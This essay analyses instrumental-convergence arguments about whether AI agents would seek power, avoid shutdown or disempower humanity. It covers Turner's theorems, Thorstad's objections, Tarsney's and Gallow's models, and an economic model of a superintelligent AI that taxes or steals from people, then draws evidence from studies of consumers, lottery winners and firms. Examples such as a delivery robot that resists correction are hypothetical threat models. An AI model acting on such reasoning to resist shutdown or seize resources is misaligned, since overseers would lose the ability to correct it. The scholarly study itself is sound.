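The coherence argument is an attempt to show that an agent that avoids sure losses has preferences that fit a utility function. In the counting argument, the utility function is given, and the question is which actions most utility functions favour. Turner's post connects the two by showing that relabelling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences changes the utility function that represents them in the same way. Most coherent preferences therefore favour whatever most utility functions favour, which is power wherever the power-seeking theorems apply. Turner concludes that an agent's coherence is some evidence that it will prefer to stay alive and keep its options open.

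But the vote depends on what the preferences are about. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and the model records every press, including those that do nothing after shutdown. Each first press leads to 2⁹ = 512 possible histories. If the agent can value any history, neither first press has an advantage. Turner points out that coherence over such histories gives no information about how an agent will behave, as Shah's example of a twitching robot also suggested. Demski welcomed the post because it gave a technical meaning to the vague distinction between systems that pursue goals and those that don't.

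The counting argument thus adds several premises that coherence doesn't provide. The agent's goal must concern states of the world and not exact histories. For the shutdown result, the agent must be patient. Its surroundings must offer more places to stay on one side of a choice than on the other. Finally, goals that differ only in which state gets which reward must be about equally likely, or at least not weighted heavily towards stopping. (Thornley's POST agent escapes the count because its preferential gaps mean that no single reward function describes it.)

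Coherence may matter less to the combined argument than Turner's conclusion suggests. An agent that picks at random among the stopped state, desk and sofa enters the room two times in three, and so does an agent that always picks the worst place by its own standards. Neither coherently maximises its goal, yet both enter as often as an agent that does. A defender can answer that reaching distant states in a larger world takes competent planning, and that a random agent would run into a ghost long before it reached them. That is a good reason to expect capable planners to use their options, but it doesn't determine which options they want.

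### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that fears of catastrophe depend on a much stronger claim than the theorems support. Forecasts of catastrophe require many AI systems to pursue power so far that people permanently lose control, but Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. He notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. In his view, resistance to shutdown matters mainly once a system already has a catastrophic goal, because the resistance would explain why people couldn't stop the system. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer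 others to interact with.

Turner and colleagues would accept part of this. They write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and one of their examples of keeping options open is a robot that doesn't break a vase. But avoiding shutdown can be a problem even before a system wants anything catastrophic. Suppose a delivery robot values speed slightly too much. While people can switch it off, they can correct the mistake after a few dented parcels. If it resists, the mistake remains, and the people trying to correct it become obstacles to its goal. This doesn't establish that the conflict would end in catastrophe, but it means that avoiding shutdown could cause conflict as well as help systems that already want it.

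In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten places to stay and the room has two, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland for ten-twelfths of the orderings. By the reasoning used to conclude that most agents avoid shutdown, most should now go to Dreamland and stay there. Thorstad argues that if Turner and colleagues accept this, the danger has an easy fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike, they give up counting states, and with it their reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

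I think a defender should choose the second answer, because an agent that wants to deliver parcels values every way of counting sheep at zero, so adding more ways gives it no reason to enter Dreamland. The relevant number is how many available futures differ in ways the agent's goal responds to. Most goals that engineers would give a system are about things outside Dreamland, so such a system would still usually do better by staying out of it and staying switched on. But this defence assumes something about which goals engineers choose, so the theorem no longer supports the conclusion by itself.

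The last objection is that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goal it has, even if most rearrangements of that goal would favour a different action. Thorstad compares helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, with robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone could swap these numbers, or add blackmail and murder to the options so that most rearrangements favour a crime, but this wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He got his values from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not at random. He expects a superintelligent system with even imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

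Thorstad is right that the rearrangements have no effect on the agent. Turner made a similar point in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where he presented the result as a regularity across different goals and warned readers that it wouldn't tell them when to seek power for their own goals. The count is useful only to someone who doesn't know which goal a system has, and then only if the system could really have the rearranged goals. Swapping "help" with "rob" isn't a real possibility for Thorstad, because he was brought up not to rob people. Krakovna and Kramar's swap is a better candidate, because the training data cover neither state. How far the objection succeeds therefore depends on how much a system's training settles about shutdown. Developers can train systems directly to accept shutdown, but neither Turner's theorems nor Thorstad's comparison with people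 can determine whether that lesson carries over to circumstances unlike the training.

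## Decision-theoretic analyses of power under unknown goals

Turner's theorems are about agents that collect a reward in every state they pass through. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops the rewards and states and assumes only that an agent cares about the final outcome. He uses a decision tree in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes.

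### Power as a set of lotteries

Given a decision tree, an agent's plan for every choice it might face determines how likely each outcome is. Decision theorists call these outcome probabilities a lottery. Tarsney measures an agent's power at any point in the tree by how wide a range of lotteries it can bring about from there.

His agent maximises expected utility. He assumes this and doubts the argument that agents must behave this way to avoid sure losses. He represents ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions:

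- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- No range of utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally.

A ranking of situations, such as a ranking by power, is weakly convergent if the agent, when choosing between two situations where one ranks above the other, is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets the three conditions.

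Suppose a plain ticket sends its holder to the beach or the city for a week, depending on a coin toss. A flexible ticket lets its holder choose between the same toss and a certain week in the city. Half of all agents with random preferences prefer the city to the beach, so they take the flexible ticket. The others would end up with the coin toss either way, so they pick a ticket at random. Three in four agents therefore take the flexible ticket, so it is strictly favored but not always chosen.

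An absolute preference for the better ticket requires that it let the holder raise the chance of any destination. If a basic ticket gives each of three destinations a one-third chance, and an upgrade lets the holder raise any one of them to 40 per cent and cut the others to 30, everyone who prefers some destinations to others wants the upgrade and would take some risk to get it. An agent that values the destinations at 1, 0.5 and 0 values the basic ticket at 0.5 and the upgrade at 0.55, so it would accept up to about a 9 per cent chance of ending up in the worst destination.

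Tarsney turns these two cases into definitions of power, and adds two more that allow outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner's counting does.

| Definition of more power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | The same, with room to improve in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
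| Permuted interiority | Interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

Survival fits the first definition with a little idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, since they increase power in his strongest sense only if they help with every goal. The strongest result also doesn't apply to anyone who can already make some outcome certain. The orchid grower with 100 litres can make sure that her plants get the water they need, so a larger set of lotteries can't make that outcome any more likely.

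### When power does not rank the options

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three destinations. A veto ticket lets its holder rule out one and gives the other two an even chance. A boost ticket lets its holder raise one to 60 per cent and leaves the others at 20 per cent each. The achievable lotteries overlap, since the holder of either ticket can give all three destinations an equal chance by picking at random. But only the veto ticket can make a destination impossible, and only the boost ticket can make one more likely than not. So neither ticket's set of achievable lotteries contains the other's, even if the destinations are relabelled.

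Which ticket is better depends on how much the agent values its middle destination. Suppose its best destination is worth 1, its worst 0 and its middle one m. The veto ticket is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost ticket (3 + m)/5, so the veto ticket is better if m is above one third. An agent that likes every destination but one therefore prefers the veto ticket, while an agent that likes only one prefers the boost ticket. If each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents prefer the veto ticket. Other distributions that meet all three conditions can bring that share close to 0 or close to 1.

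Tarsney uses a pair of options like this to prove that no ranking of all situations can be even weakly convergent. Predicting the choice requires knowing something about how the agent acquired its goals.

The prediction improves when one option comes close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose a third ticket gives the agent's chosen destination a 95 per cent chance and each of the others 2.5 per cent. Every agent with a preference would choose it over the boost ticket, and would also choose it over the veto ticket unless m is above about 0.95. With the same independent draws, about 95 agents in 100 would choose it over the veto ticket.

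Few agents could just pick such a ticket, however. If an attempt to get one succeeds three times in four and otherwise leads to the worst destination, about 44 per cent of these agents would give up a veto ticket to try, and at even odds none would. Tarsney leaves calculations of this kind to later work, though he thinks the most interesting ones would concern agents that have a limited chance of success and for whom failure would be very bad. He concludes that his results are more informative about a superhuman system with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one living among many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out pleasant things such as a quiet private life. An AI with sharply diminishing returns to resources would be among the agents that are easy to please, so it would need good odds before trying for power.

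### Random desires and small biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from similar ignorance but finds much weaker tendencies. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. Each possible world satisfies her to a random degree, and these degrees are independent of one another and have the same average.

Gallow's possible worlds include Sia's actions as well as their outcomes. Someone choosing among the holiday tickets cared only about the destination, but Sia may also care which ticket she used, and may refuse the upgrade because she dislikes upgrades. Gallow proves that when no later choice follows, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, whether or not her desires cover her own actions. If they do, each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her choice, which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four.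 He still finds three biases in her choices.

Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle, while the value of a sure thing is a single random number and is more often the best or the worst on offer. If her desires all follow the same bell curve, the standard deviation of an option's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certainty and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. Offered one certainty and two unrelated coin tosses, she would take the certainty about 37 per cent of the time and each toss about 32 per cent. Gallow's example, with three options of differing uncertainty, gives 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

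She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Keeping them leaves her two possible outcomes to choose from, while changing them leaves only one. If the values she assigns to all three outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This calculation assumes that she judges the future by her present desires, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires this.

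Finally, Sia tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. If a game offers ten prizes one after another and ends when she takes one, she turns down the first prize nine times in ten, because it is her favourite only one time in ten.

This last bias is the largest of the three, and it resembles Turner's result about keeping options open. But Gallow shows that it needn't lead Sia to protect her life. Suppose she can stop safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and that each time she survives she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. If she can pull it at most twice, plans everything in advance and has normally distributed desires, the best plan starts with a pull about 64 per cent of the time. Two of the biases conflict here, since stopping leaves nothing to chance but pulling the trigger can give her more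 choices later. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger in one commenter's example.

Gallow doesn't find a bias towards power or resources because neither reliably leaves less to chance or gives an agent more choices later. If anything, Sia would make her future less predictable by improving her own mind. Killing everyone might leave her with fewer decisions, since other agents force decisions on each other, and the outcome of an attempt would depend on how people fought back. Acquiring resources also takes time, so if Sia wants only to fetch a carton of milk as soon as possible, it would delay her. Even a bias towards a choice wouldn't be enough to predict it. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will say exactly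 500,000,000.

Gallow himself identified his probability distribution over desires as the assumption to challenge, and the objection is serious. A Sia who wants paperclips likes two worlds with a trillion paperclips equally, even if different factories made them. Such a goal has practically no chance of arising if her desire for each world is independent of her desires for the others. People care about how things happen as well as how they end, so Gallow is right not to exclude goals that depend on both. But a system that cares mainly about a distant result and little about how it comes about is closer to Tarsney's agent than to Gallow's.

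### Three grades of claim

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power often run together. He calls them Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:

- Some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

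Gallow hopes to be paid every month, but points out that very few people seek control of the world. Part of the reason is that they would fail, but most people also find the prospect unappealing. Even something that would help may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might serve Gallow's ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

Tarsney's theorems prove that power is useful, given his definitions. They also prove that agents will pursue it when the options are ranked and choosing the more powerful one involves no sacrifice, but these conditions are rarely met. Gallow's results also favor pursuit, though of other means and usually by small margins. Turner's theorems support the pursuit of open options under certain conditions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's support the pursuit of resources by agents that can gain more than they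 use and have nothing to lose by it.

None of these results reaches the catastrophic grade alone. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power comes closest, but it depends on a good chance of success, a disappointing alternative, and one agent's power coming at the expense of other people's, which his definitions don't imply. He describes friends ordering a pizza who are each so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings he asked for, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

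Reaching the top grade also requires a particular sort of goal. Thorstad notes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without wanting to take over. He suggests two kinds of misalignment that might be bad enough: giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or having another goal that can become valuable enough to outweigh that harm. Nayebi tried to remove the second danger by capping the task reward.

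### Taking or trading

An agent that wants more resources must still decide how to get them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own all the zinc, so the AI can either buy it or steal it.

If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it, the AI trades. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI may do better by taking a little than by driving them away. If they can't leave, it still benefits when they produce more. Suppose it can either take everything now, worth 10, and then only 2 in each later period because discouraged people produce less, or impose a tax that yields 6 in every period. With discount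 factor δ, taxing is worth 6/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. Here a longer time horizon makes an acquisitive agent less destructive.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so people make only what they need for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. If ignoring them is worth 3 to the AI and the zinc is worth 4 on delivery, it will accept the offer when its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.75.

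The AI holds back in these cases because people are worth more to it as producers than any replacement would be. Thompson argues that this would be true because the AI's computing power has better uses than routine work. But people also use land and energy that could support machines. If machines on the same land would bring in 8 per period, stealing is worth 10 + 8δ/(1 − δ), which beats a tax of 6 at every discount factor, so even a patient AI would steal. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests they could pay it to limit the harm it does, but they would need to have something it wanted.

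Thompson also expects such a system to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But a long-lived agent need not care about the distant future, as the heating controller shows. Patience also offers people only limited protection. Thompson compares the patient monopolist to a rational autocrat, and accepts that it might instead be a rational slave-owner that feeds and educates people because that makes them produce more. He counts this as avoiding catastrophe, but people living under such a ruler would have permanently lost control of their future.

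## Evidence from consumers

Tarsney, Gallow and Thompson each had to assume something about what their agents want. People already have wants, and economists have detailed records of how they spend, earn and save, and have measured how consistently individuals choose. If avoiding waste made agents acquisitive, one might expect the most consistent people to want the most.

### What purchases reveal

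Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese, and prices change from one week to the next.

| | Bread | Cheese | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | $10 | $8 |

In week 1, she could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more food. If she always has a use for more food, she must prefer the first basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 implies that she prefers the second. No fixed set of preferences fits both purchases.

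Economists call this way of inferring preferences revealed preference. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other would have cost no more, and strictly so if the other would have cost less. Her purchases pass the test if no cycle of these preferences includes a strict one. Anyone who maximises a utility function that always rises with more goods will pass. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases passes, some such utility function explains them all.

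Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a version of the theorem with numbers. Purchases pass exactly when we can give each basket t a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of baskets s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s − cost of t),

where both costs are at the prices the shopper faced when she bought t. The number λₜ is the shadow price of her money at that time. For the bread and cheese, the conditions are

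u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible if both shadow prices are positive. If both can be zero, setting u₁ = u₂ satisfies the two conditions and the inconsistency disappears.

Failing the test therefore shows inconsistency only in someone who has a use for more money. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets could make any purchases. The theorem excludes her by assuming local non-satiation, which means that for any basket there is another, as similar to it as you like, that the shopper prefers. Purchases that fit such preferences also fit a utility function that rises with every good. Treating a pass as evidence that a shopper always wants more would therefore be circular, as it was with Alice's fruit.

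A shopper whose wants are limited can pass too. Suppose she needs exactly two loaves and two cheeses, and has $20. She spends $8 whether bread costs $1 and cheese $3, or bread costs $3 and cheese $1. Someone who had only $8 and wanted as many pairs of bread and cheese as possible would have bought the same baskets. The unspent $12 distinguishes the two shoppers, but researchers usually take a shopper's budget to be whatever she spent. Even if they could see the $12, they couldn't tell whether she had no use for it or was saving it for something else, such as shoes.

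### What a trader could take from shoppers

Researchers often measure how badly someone fails the test with Afriat's efficiency index, the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that the contradictions disappear. In the bread and cheese example it is 0.8. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) instead proposes measuring how much money a trader could take from the shopper. The trader would buy the first basket at week 2's prices and the second at week 1's, for $8 each, and sell each to the shopper for the $10 she was willing to pay. His $4 profit is 20 per cent of the $20 she spends.

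The two measures can disagree because the efficiency index depends on the smallest violation in a cycle. If the first basket had cost $9.99 in week 2, the index would be an almost perfect 0.999, but the trader could still take about 10 per cent.

Echenique and colleagues used checkout records of the food that 494 households bought at four stores in a Midwestern American city from 1991 to 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households made inconsistent choices at least once. A hypothetical trader exploiting the average inconsistency could have taken about 6 per cent of a household's food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household spending the average $213, though no such losses were recorded. Inconsistencies were less severe among households with incomes above $20,000 and those with more than four members.

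Even the 6 per cent may overstate the inconsistency. The records contain shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons, and when Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors of that size, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. Their test is lenient by design, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected rationality for only about 5 per cent of the violations. They also simulated households that divided the same budgets at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households made inconsistent choices, far fewer than the real ones. They saw this as a weakness of random behaviour as a benchmark, since random choices can look very close to rational ones. It also means that a household's choices could be consistent without any planning.

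### Consistency and wealth

A test that assumes people want more can't measure how much they want, but researchers can compare people's scores on it with their wealth. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) found in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each online. In each one, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that a fair toss would decide which one paid out. A point in one account usually cost more than a point in the other. The average efficiency index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions among a participant's choices. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher on average, and older people scored lower.

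A high consistency score doesn't require a strong desire for money. Someone who always puts everything into the same account, even when it is the more expensive one, gets a perfect score, as does someone who always makes the two payouts equal. Choi and colleagues measured willingness to take risks by the share of points a person put in the cheaper account, which offers a higher average payout but a less certain one. This measure had a correlation of 0.113 with consistency, so more consistent participants were only slightly more willing to take risks for larger payouts.

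The experiment couldn't have detected satiation either, because participants had to spend their whole budget. Choi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on giving, by Raymond Fisman and others, in which people could leave money unused. Most left none, and those who left some also tended to make contradictory choices often. This is some evidence that consistent people take free money. But they could collect it by moving a pointer on a screen, which makes this the easiest case for the claim that coherent agents want more, and it doesn't show what they would give up to get it.

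The main wealth comparison covers 517 households and uses the score of whoever handled the family's finances. After controlling for income, education, occupation, age and family structure, the estimated difference in wealth is 18 per cent, but the standard error is compatible with a range of about 3 to 33 per cent. Adding measures of past income, risk tolerance, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the estimate. The comparison excludes pensions and, because it uses the logarithm of wealth, households with negative wealth. When Choi and colleagues measured wealth in euros instead, the statistical evidence for the association was weaker (p = 0.054).

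They interpret the result as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. Having money might also make people calmer or more practised at financial choices, or an unmeasured factor might affect both wealth and decision-making. Their paper also cites work by John Karl Scholz and others in which a model of optimal saving, given each household's earnings history, accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variation in wealth. If that is right, less of the variation is left for differences in decision-making to explain.

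Even if consistency does lead to wealth, it need not do so by making people want more. Households with more consistent decision-makers kept less of their wealth in bank accounts and were more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law favours. Suppose two people save the same amount, and one earns 2 per cent a year and the other 1 per cent. After 17 years the first has about 18 per cent more, though both wanted the same thing and gave up the same amount to get it. The first person does end up with more, whatever her motives, but someone saving for a fixed sum could use the higher return to put away less each month.

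How consistent a person is may also depend on the setting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the meat and vegetables that 1,055 people in southern China bought at the supermarket with the same people's choices between accounts in an experiment like the Dutch one. The average efficiency index was about 0.94 in both settings, but people's scores in one were uncorrelated with their scores in the other.

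Some of this is probably noise. Testing at the 5 per cent level, Chen and colleagues could distinguish 77 per cent of people from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23 per cent in the supermarket. In a second experiment with 302 other shoppers, scores on decisions about risk, sharing and food had correlations between 0.25 and 0.41, so consistency carries over to some extent between similar tasks on the same day. The supermarket result makes it harder to argue that the Dutch scores measure an ability people use everywhere. It is also a reason to doubt arguments that treat coherence as a single quantity that simply rises with intelligence.

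### What people do with a windfall

Lotteries offer more direct evidence about wanting more, because they give some people extra money by chance. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) studied about 200,000 players of three Swedish lotteries, aged 21 to 64 when they played. It compared winners of large prizes only with players who had the same chance of winning them, so that differences in how many tickets people bought wouldn't distort the results.

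Cesarini and colleagues found that winning one million kronor (about $140,000, or nearly six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income) reduced yearly earnings by about 5.5 per cent of the average. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, or 4 per cent less, and were about two percentage points less likely to work at all. Their earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for at least ten years. They didn't use the money to start businesses, and their income from self-employment fell. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that for every 100 kronor won, a 20-year-old earns about 17 kronor less over a lifetime, and a 60-year-old about 4 kronor less.

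Extra resources therefore made people try slightly less hard to get more. Most winners went on working nearly as much as before, so a million kronor didn't come close to satisfying them. But although they could have used the money to acquire more resources, they mostly used it to live a little more comfortably.

This is also how a perfectly consistent person who always wants more could behave. Suppose a worker has 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time, earns 1 unit of money an hour, and values the result at

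ln(money) + ln(free time).

If his wages are his only income, he should work 40 hours a week. If he also receives 2 units of money a week from a prize, he should work 39 hours, which gives him 41 units and 41 hours of free time. If the prize pays 80 units a week, he should stop working altogether. Like the farmer with 125 litres, he would still prefer to have more, but he would no longer work to get it.

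### Saving, and spending it all

In economists' standard account of saving, a rational consumer also stops accumulating. In the life-cycle theory that Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg developed in the 1950s, people save while they work in order to spend in retirement. Suppose a woman earns 60 a year for 40 years, lives for another 20, gets no interest and wants to spend the same amount every year. She earns 2,400, so she spends 40 a year. Her savings grow to 800 by the day she retires and fall to zero by the day she dies. She would have welcomed more money at every age, but by her own standards, any money left when she died would have been wasted.

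Real people don't know when they will die, so a careful person keeps a reserve, and many want to leave something to their children. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in 2004 that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of them. Choi and colleagues note that standard life-cycle models instead predict the same saving rate for people with high and low lifetime incomes. Christopher Carroll argued in 2000 that even a wish to leave bequests can't account for how much the very richest save, and suggested that they value wealth for its own sake or for the status and power it brings. If he is right, some people come close to seeking resources without limit, but they do so because of what they want, and a less consistent person could want the same things just as much.

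### Which restraints are human

The lottery winners and the retired saver show that a coherent agent can slow down or stop acquiring resources, but their reasons may not apply to an AI system. The worker stops because he values his free time, whereas a program whose goal gives no weight to rest would lose nothing by working every hour, unless it had another use for its computing time. People are also mortal, roughly equal in strength, and constrained by laws, taxes and their neighbours' opinions. A Swede with an extra million kronor has no realistic way of taking over the country, so his behaviour is little evidence of what he would do if he could.

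Mortality makes a large difference. Suppose an agent never dies, earns 5 per cent a year on its wealth, and values each year's spending by its logarithm. If δ is its yearly discount factor, its best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − δ of its wealth each year and invest the rest, which multiplies its wealth by 1.05δ a year. With δ = 0.99, its wealth grows by about 4 per cent a year and doubles roughly every 18 years for ever. A less patient agent, with δ = 0.94, also wastes nothing, but its wealth shrinks by 1.3 per cent a year.

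The limits of the tests do carry over to language models, since an experiment that forces its subject to spend the whole budget hides satiation in a model as well as in a person. None of these studies measured both how consistently people choose and how they respond to a windfall. Giving the Dutch budget task to Swedish lottery players could show whether the more consistent winners cut their hours by more or by less. The theory allows either result. If the worker weighted free time three times as heavily as money, his choices would be just as consistent, but he would work 20 hours a week instead of 40, and a prize of 2 units a week would cut his hours by one and a half instead of one.

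## Evidence from firms and from models of market selection

Unlike the Swedish lottery winners, firms do not value free time, and they can outlive their founders by centuries. Omohundro compared machines that seek more matter and energy to profit-seeking corporations. But a firm that wastes nothing and pursues only profit may still choose not to grow beyond a certain size.

### The most profitable size

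Suppose a workshop can sell any number of chairs at $10 each, and making q chairs costs q²/2 dollars. Each chair costs more than the one before, perhaps because the workers have to do overtime. The workshop's profit is 10q − q²/2 dollars. Another chair adds $10 to its income and about q dollars to its costs, so its profit is highest at ten chairs, where it is $50. At 20 chairs the workshop would sell twice as many chairs but make no profit, because it would take in $200 and spend $200.

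If someone gave the workshop $1,000, it would still make ten chairs and hand the money to its owners. The owners may want as much money as they can get, but they make the most by keeping the workshop small.

A firm whose managers care about size behaves differently from one that maximises profit. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that large firms try to maximise sales, subject to making enough profit to satisfy shareholders. If the workshop's owners insist on a profit of $32, it makes 16 chairs, which sell for $160 and cost $128 to make. It gives up $18 of profit to sell six more chairs than the profit-maximising number.

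Growth is profitable under other conditions. If every chair sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, however many the workshop makes, each one adds $4 to profit, and the workshop should expand for as long as the price holds. Economies of scale also reward growth. A factory that pays $1,000 for a machine and then $2 a chair loses $200 on 100 chairs but makes $7,000 on 1,000.

Market power can also make growth profitable, though not necessarily by raising output. Suppose two firms with no costs share a market in which the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If each maximizes its profit given the other's output, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one buys the other, it can cut total output to 6 units, sell them at 6 each and earn 36. The rival is worth 20 to the buyer but only 16 to its present owners, so both sides gain at any price between 16 and 20.

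All these firms avoid waste, but their costs and markets differ, and those differences determine whether wanting profit makes a firm want to be large.

### Managers with cash to spend

Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers tend to push firms past their most profitable size. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also reward middle managers by promoting them, and growth supplies the new posts this requires. Paying cash to shareholders shrinks what managers control and makes it more likely that they will have to ask investors for money and answer their questions.

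Jensen expected the problem to be worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project worth more than it costs. Any further project would lose money, so a firm run for its owners would pay the cash out to them.

His main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with more reserves and refineries than it needed while its profits were high. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 per cent of the total for the 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. They kept spending heavily on exploration and development, although estimates of the return ranged from under 60 to 90 cents in present value per dollar spent. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas industrial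 firms' tended to rise when they announced more investment. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, including a retailer (Mobil) and a maker of office equipment (Exxon).

Stockholders gained when the companies shrank. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. The three bought back between 25 and 53 per cent of their shares and cut their spending, and their stockholders gained between 20 and 35 per cent of the firms' market value. Diamond-Shamrock instead cut its dividend and spent more on exploration, and its value fell by 2 per cent on the day it announced these changes.

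Jensen thought debt could keep managers from spending spare cash, for much the same reason that Strotz's savers tied up their money. Managers can go back on a promise of higher dividends, but lenders who aren't paid their interest can take the firm to a bankruptcy court. He cited studies in which share prices rose by as much as 21.9 per cent over two days when firms replaced shares with debt, and fell by as much as 9.9 per cent when they did the opposite.

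These figures are consistent with Jensen's theory but don't prove it. Interest payments reduce a firm's tax bill, and Jensen accepted that this explains some, but not all, of the gains. Managers who wrongly expected oil prices to recover would have drilled too much even if they had cared only about their shareholders. The industry had also just been through an exceptional decade.

A doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Tobin's q, agency costs and corporate control*, tested the theory on takeovers. Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The thesis found that q was markedly lower in firms with more free cash flow, even after adjusting for industry, and that the returns to good and poor takeovers could differ by as much as 10 per cent. The correlation could also arise without any waste, because firms with few good projects have a low q and, by definition,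 more free cash.

Many firms do return cash to their owners. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a working paper on payouts since Jensen's article, firms that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate public stock markets by value or by earnings. In *The lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) credits Jensen with helping make the governance of American firms more efficient. If he is right, owners got more of their money back because they gained more control over managers, not because managers became better at pursuing their own aims.

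### A coherent manager in a wasteful firm

Whether overexpansion is a failure of coherence depends on whose goals we count. Suppose the workshop's manager owns 5 per cent of it and values every chair it makes at 20 cents, because a bigger workshop brings him status. He chooses q to maximise

0.05 × (10q − q²/2) + 0.2q,

which gives q = 14. The workshop's profit falls from $50 to $42. His share of the loss is 40 cents, and he gains 80 cents' worth of status. He wastes nothing by his own standards.

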